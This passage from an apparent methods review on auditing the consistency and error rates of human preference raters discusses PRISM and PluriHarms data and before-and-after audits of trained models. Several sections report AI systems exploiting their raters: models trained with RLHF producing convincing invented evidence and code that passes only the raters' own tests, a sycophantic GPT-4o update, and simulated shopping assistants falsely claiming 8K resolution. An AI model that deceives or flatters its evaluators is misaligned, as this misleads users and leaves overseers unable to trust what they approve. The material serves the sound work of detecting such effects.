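The average probably comes from a different set of pairs. A robustness check with the same similarity cut-off lists 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, and an average of 23.7 is plausible for that set. The raters in Kirk and colleagues' study scored up to four answers to each opening message and usually two at each later turn, which would produce tens of thousands of pairs with the same prompt. If most of the 43,933 pairs share a prompt, the 54.9% mainly shows that people gave different scores to different answers, as Kirk and colleagues asked them to. The claim that a typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs may come from the same set.

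In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the answer and the AI system were all identical. For example, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They attributed four to mistakes such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view.

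We can't tell from these cases how often raters contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points. This selection also inflates the average difference. With the occasion noise in the worked example, repeat ratings of identical items differ by 10 points on average, but the average is 21 among those that differ by at least 15. The average in the PRISM cases is 35, still well above 21, so these raters may have been unusually noisy on these items.

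Some of the repeat ratings may have been given at the same time. In PRISM, after the opening message, raters scored two answers from the same system together, and the system could have produced the same answer twice. Several of the examples are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as thanks for helpful advice, which people rarely type twice in the same words. A rater who saw two identical answers together might have lowered one score to choose between them.

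The classification also depends on judgment, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They report that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes. But generic content was one of their signs of a non-attitude, so this result is weak evidence that the categories are real.

**Shifts between wordings.** Two of the equivalent PluriHarms pairs show why direction matters:

| Subject of the prompts | Scores differing by more than 30 points | Average shift |
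|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | +1.1 points |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | −14.9 points |

The inconsistency rates are almost the same, but only the reactor prompts show a substantial shift in one direction. With 91 raters, a shift of 14.9 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two prompts are equivalent, someone could make the request look less harmful by choosing the second wording. However, the first prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and some raters may reasonably have judged that worse than the second prompt's request to maximize power output. A follow-up study would need more pairs of wordings, and identical repeats as a control.

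### Whether inconsistent raters are too lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues' main evidence of a directional bias comes from a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected for a random group of prompts. Raters with a below-median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

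This is a correlation between raters, so it does not show that any rater's scores shift in one direction when she is inconsistent. The ratio does not use repeated items, and prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who distinguishes carefully between them may therefore have a higher ratio than one who gives them all the same score.

The upper limit of the scale can also produce such a correlation. Suppose a lenient rater gives three mild prompts on one theme scores of 10, 20 and 30, and three serious prompts on another theme scores of 70, 80 and 90. A strict rater adds 20 points to each score but cannot go above 100, so she gives 30, 40, 50, 90, 100 and 100. Her average inconsistency ratio is 0.066, compared with 0.086 for the lenient rater. The strict rater looks more consistent, even if both would repeat their scores exactly if asked again.

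Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority judgment of whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The reported figure appears to add these two comparisons together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Only the first comparison removes the less consistent raters, so the figure for removing them is 11.3%.

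Even 11.3% is hard to interpret unless the researchers also remove half of the raters at random for comparison. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, for which a small change in the group of raters can reverse the majority. For example, if 52 of 100 raters consider a prompt harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will have the opposite majority more than a quarter of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply to several objections, including that better statistical models could account for the noise. They answer that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies, and that standard models poorly handle errors that lean in one direction. The first point is convincing, because a developer should rewrite a confusing question but may want to discard ratings of greetings. The second relies partly on the correlation between raters, though the reactor prompts give it some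 support.

They answer the objection that raters were simply careless by saying that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. They also accept that weak preferences can be useful, and say that training on a rater's choices can be defensible if she chooses one answer in 75% of contexts. Such a rater would flip on 37.5% of repeats, which is higher than the rate they report for either PRISM or PluriHarms.

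They agree that it is unknown how common these problems are elsewhere, or whether removing inconsistent ratings would improve a reward model. Repeating items adds to the cost of rating, but they argue that even a few repeats are useful and suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items. They used a cut-off of 15 points, but recommend measuring differences on items with an obvious answer and setting the limit 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference. With the noise in the worked example, that limit would be between 22 and 25 points, close to the repeatability coefficient.

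### Choosing the next step

In the table below, the flip rate comes from identical repeats, and the developer compares it with the baseline for pairs with similar quality gaps. The net shift comes from altered repeats, except in the last row.

| Flip rate | Net shift | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within limits | Within limits | No sign of change, but raters may share an error or respond to a feature nobody tested | Have experts check a sample of the winning answers |
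| Above limits | Within limits | Answers have become harder to judge, or raters are guessing | Check the catch items and the flip rate on old pairs |
| Below limits | Within limits | Raters remember their verdicts, or an untested feature dominates their choices | Ask which items they recognized, and have experts check the winners |
| Within limits | Outside limits | The tested feature sways verdicts, and the flip rate does not reveal it | Check whether the feature deserves credit and whether the shift recurs with new raters |
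| Above limits | Outside limits | The feature sways verdicts, and raters are also less certain | Test the feature separately on close and clear pairs |
| Below limits | Outside limits | The feature may be strong enough to outweigh quality | Stop using the affected verdicts for training until experts have checked them |
| Any | Outside limits on identical repeats | Raters' standards have drifted between showings | Review the instructions, retrain the raters and repeat the study with random order |

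## Repeating the measurement after a model has been trained on the verdicts

An audit measures how raters judge a particular set of answers. Training a system on their verdicts changes the answers it gives, so error rates from an earlier audit may no longer apply. To find out how well the raters judge the trained system's answers, a developer has to repeat the audit on those answers.

### How an audit goes out of date

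A simple model treats the judge as a random function, which means that for each question she gives each possible verdict with a fixed probability. Some of her errors are random and others are systematic. The developer doesn't know which questions cause the systematic errors, but assumes that these questions are at most a small share of the total, such as 2%.

That 2% share depends on which questions the developer counts. It might hold for the questions people ordinarily ask. But someone judging a trained system has to answer the questions its outputs raise, such as whether a quotation supports a claim, and these may be very different from ordinary ones.

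Suppose a judge is always wrong on 2% of ordinary questions and randomly wrong 10% of the time on the rest. After training, the questions that she always gets wrong make up 30% of those she faces:

| | Ordinary questions | Questions the trained system raises |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 2% | 30% |
| Errors with one verdict | 11.8% | 37.0% |
| Errors with a majority of five verdicts | 2.8% | 30.6% |
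| Flip rate on identical repeats | 17.6% | 12.6% |

Taking the majority of five verdicts removes most of the rater's errors before the model is trained, but few of her errors afterwards. Her flip rate falls because more of the questions are now ones she gets wrong every time.

A little optimization can raise the share of questions that the judge always gets wrong from 2% to 30%. Suppose each answer has a 2% chance of raising such a question, and that any answer that does always receives the top score. If the developer generates 18 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will raise such a question about 30% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁸). More generally, if training makes no question more than w times as common as before, the share that the judge always gets wrong cannot exceed 2% × w.

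The developer can sample the trained system's outputs to see which questions the judge now has to decide, but still has to measure how often the judge gets them wrong. An audit from before training can remain useful, at least for programmed verifiers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the results of such an audit correlated strongly with where the software tests later gave undeserved rewards (rank correlation 0.80).

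### A before-and-after study

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, set aside about 200 answers that both raters and experts have judged, and keep them out of the training data.
2. After training, have the old and new versions of the system answer the same new questions. Mix these answers with the old set and hide which version wrote them. Each rater should see only one version's answer to a question, because the other answer might reveal a mistake.
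3. One to two weeks later, show each rater a random fifth of her answers from each version again.
4. Have experts with more time judge a random sample of answers from both versions, including answers that the raters rejected. The experts should not know the version or the raters' verdict.
5. Compare the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that raters approve) and the false-negative rate (the share of right answers that they reject) between the two versions.

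As in trend scoring, re-rating the old set shows whether the raters have changed. If they have become more lenient, comparing the new version's false-positive rate with the original audit's would exaggerate the effect of training. Comparing it with the old version's rate in the same study avoids this problem.

If the raters' errors are random, both error rates should stay the same on questions of the same difficulty. If the system has learned to exploit the raters, the false-positive rate should rise while the system's scores improve. The false-negative rate may fall too, since a feature that makes wrong answers convincing can also help right ones. The table compares a system whose answers have improved with one that has exploited its raters:

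| | Before training | After: better answers | After: exploited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Approval rate | 55% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Wrong answers approved, per 100 answers | 15 | 10.5 | 22.5 |

Approval rises by 7.5 points in both cases, so only the experts' verdicts distinguish them. The study needs about 163 wrong answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 30% to 45%. If half of the answers are wrong, experts have to check about 330 answers from each version, or more if a few raters supply most of the verdicts. A developer who repeats the study for every version can also set control limits for both error rates, as in "Deciding how much inconsistency is a warning sign".

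Experts would have fewer answers to check if they checked only the approved ones. This would give the share of approved answers that are wrong, which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls false trust. In that study, half of the AI's answers were wrong. When participants saw arguments both for and against an answer, they approved 57.3% of answers, and 40.9% of the approved answers were wrong. Their false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they approved, was therefore 0.573 × 0.409 / 0.5 = 47%.

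False trust is a poor measure of change in the raters, because it also depends on how often the system is right. Suppose the system's accuracy rises from 50% to 80% while the raters' false-positive rate rises from 30% to 45% and their false-negative rate stays at 20%. False trust falls from 27% to 12%, even though the raters miss a larger share of the wrong answers.

### Why false positives can rise

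*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimization concentrates mistakes where reviewers miss them. The paper is about AI agents that research the safety of later AI systems. Training these agents on human feedback discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they overlook, so the mistakes that remain are mostly hard to catch.

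Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but do not measure it. Their examples of errors in current systems include attempts to cheat on impossible programming tasks. They say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, but expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

Training can raise the share of mistakes that raters miss without making any mistake harder to see. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes on a set of questions, of which raters always catch 80 and always miss 20. Training removes 72 of the 80 visible mistakes and none of the 20 that raters miss. The false-positive rate rises from 20% to 71% (20 of 28), but raters still approve the same 20 wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues also make the stronger claim that optimization could make errors harder to spot over time. In that case, raters might approve more wrong answers.

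To distinguish the two, researchers can compare false-positive rates on the questions that both versions get wrong. In the example, there are 28 such questions, and raters miss the mistake on 20 of them both before and after training, so the rate does not change. If the rate had risen, the wrong answers themselves would have become more convincing. Researchers who group questions by difficulty should go by how hard the question is, not by how subtle the mistake in the answer is, because grouping by subtlety would hide the change they are looking for.

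Answers can become harder to judge even when the system isn't trained on human verdicts. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a system trained only to get grade-school mathematics problems right wrote solutions that people struggled to check in limited time. Comparison with a control version trained on correct answers instead of verdicts therefore shows how much of a rise in rating errors comes from training in general.

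Kirchner and colleagues also trained a system to write both correct and deliberately wrong solutions that would convince a smaller AI model. In each round, they retrained the smaller model to tell the two apart. Over the rounds, people became more accurate at judging the correct solutions and less accurate at judging the wrong ones. An average over both kinds could have hidden these opposite changes, so a study should report false positives and false negatives separately.

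### The first direct test with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared human raters' errors before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to produce answers that people rate highly. They describe their work as the first systematic study of whether ordinary RLHF unintentionally makes systems better at misleading people.

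In the first task, the system chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the second task, the system wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

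Wen and colleagues trained the systems on substitutes for these raters' verdicts rather than the verdicts themselves. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on earlier human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple tests raters tended to write.

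The raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the systems before and after training, without knowing which version they were seeing:

| | Questions, reward from similar judgments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

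The systems' accuracy barely improved. The false-positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increases do not come from the removal of obvious mistakes. The estimates are imprecise, though, because the sampling plan provides only about 100 such questions per comparison. If each question has one verdict per version, the 95% interval is roughly 11 to 38 points for the first increase and 5 to 32 for the programs.

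Several results count against random error as the explanation. After training with the first reward model, 58.5% of verdicts were wrong, more than random guessing would produce. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the comparison, made more errors on the trained system. They didn't seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained system's programs (558 seconds on average, versus 540).

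The programming raters also seem to have made many of the same mistakes. Different raters' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63. If raters simply marked each program right or wrong, two raters disagreed on at most 18.5% of programs. If their errors had been independent and occurred at the lower of the two error rates, 31.3%, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.313 × 0.687 = 43%. More verdicts per program would therefore have corrected only some of the errors.

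The raters' comments suggest how the trained systems misled them. Arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent and cited more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the rater wrote. One wrong program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained system's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

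As a control, Wen and colleagues trained systems on the correct answers and had people judge 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than training in general, were the cause.

### Criticism of the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the systems had trained with much less information than the original paper implied. In the question-answering task, neither reward model saw the passage, so neither could check whether an answer was right. The system being trained saw only a short opening section of it. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the full ones and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question.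 A system trained this way can earn more reward by arguing persuasively but has little chance to learn to answer correctly.

The researchers repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model, a newer language model, written-out reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They conclude that the system had learned to earn more reward while becoming less accurate entirely because of the missing text.

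Their control run does not support the word "entirely". When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the written-out reasoning therefore seems to have made a difference too.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, so they can't tell whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also retrained the system in only one of the three settings. For the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that programs could not exceed 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense code.

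Wen and colleagues said that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters also lack the time to check everything. But their paper does not mention these limits, and a developer would normally let the system read the passage it has to answer questions about.

The human ratings are still evidence that training can produce wrong answers that more people approve. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary training does so, or of how large the effect is. The experiment is also dated, since its systems had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than those developers train in 2026.

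### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

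OpenAI still considers user ratings useful and says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it acknowledges that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. In the before-and-after study's terms, a thumbs-up for a flattering but bad answer is a false positive. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and compared measures such as their ratings and usage with those for the existing version. The results looked good, as did most of OpenAI's automated tests. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users liked it, then began to withdraw it on April 28, four days after the rollout started.

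The user test could not have settled the matter, because it relied partly on the same kind of verdict used to train the updated model. If agreeable answers earn undeservedly high ratings in training, they will also earn them in the test. The expert testers provided a partly independent check, and OpenAI later said it should have paid closer attention to them.

The case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no error rates from before and after the update. Its account therefore doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

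Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used a simulation to isolate the effect of immediate ratings. They trained AI shopping assistants on ratings from customers simulated by another language model. When customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose steadily during training, but the value they got from their purchases fell and eventually became negative. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers saw the simulated outcome of a purchase before rating the assistant, both satisfaction and value improved.

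These results depend on how well a language model imitates customers, so they can't show how large the effect would be with real customers. But the method suggests an alternative to expert verdicts. When an answer leads to a decision with a clear result, a developer can ask users to rate the answer again once they know that result.

### Combining repeats with a before-and-after comparison

None of the studies reviewed here measured both how often raters changed their verdicts on identical repeats and how their errors changed after a model was trained. Wen and colleagues measured the change in errors, but deliberately showed each rater a question only once because seeing it again might help the rater judge it. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of AI systems on engineering problems, fifteen experts each labeled seven answers a second time without seeing their first labels. Their two sets of labels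 agreed well (kappa 0.83), but the study did not compare a system before and after training on their verdicts.

Without repeats, a higher false-positive rate could mean that raters are firmly convinced by more wrong answers or that they are guessing more often. Suppose each rater judges wrong answers from both versions twice, with these results:

| | Before training | After: firmly convinced | After: guessing |
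|---|---|---|---|
| Approved both times | 12% | 35% | 21% |
| Approved once | 36% | 20% | 48% |
| Rejected both times | 52% | 45% | 31% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 45% | 45% |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers approved both times plus half the share approved once. In the middle column, the flip rate falls from 36% to 20% because raters now approve a third of the wrong answers both times. These raters may need a way to check facts. In the last column, the flip rate rises to 48%, close to the 50% expected from random verdicts. Those raters may need more time or clearer answers.

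To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a flip rate of 36% from one of 20%, raters would need to repeat their verdicts on about 123 wrong answers from each version of the model. At three minutes per verdict, the 246 repeats would take about 12 hours of raters' time. The human part of the study by Wen and colleagues took 150 hours.
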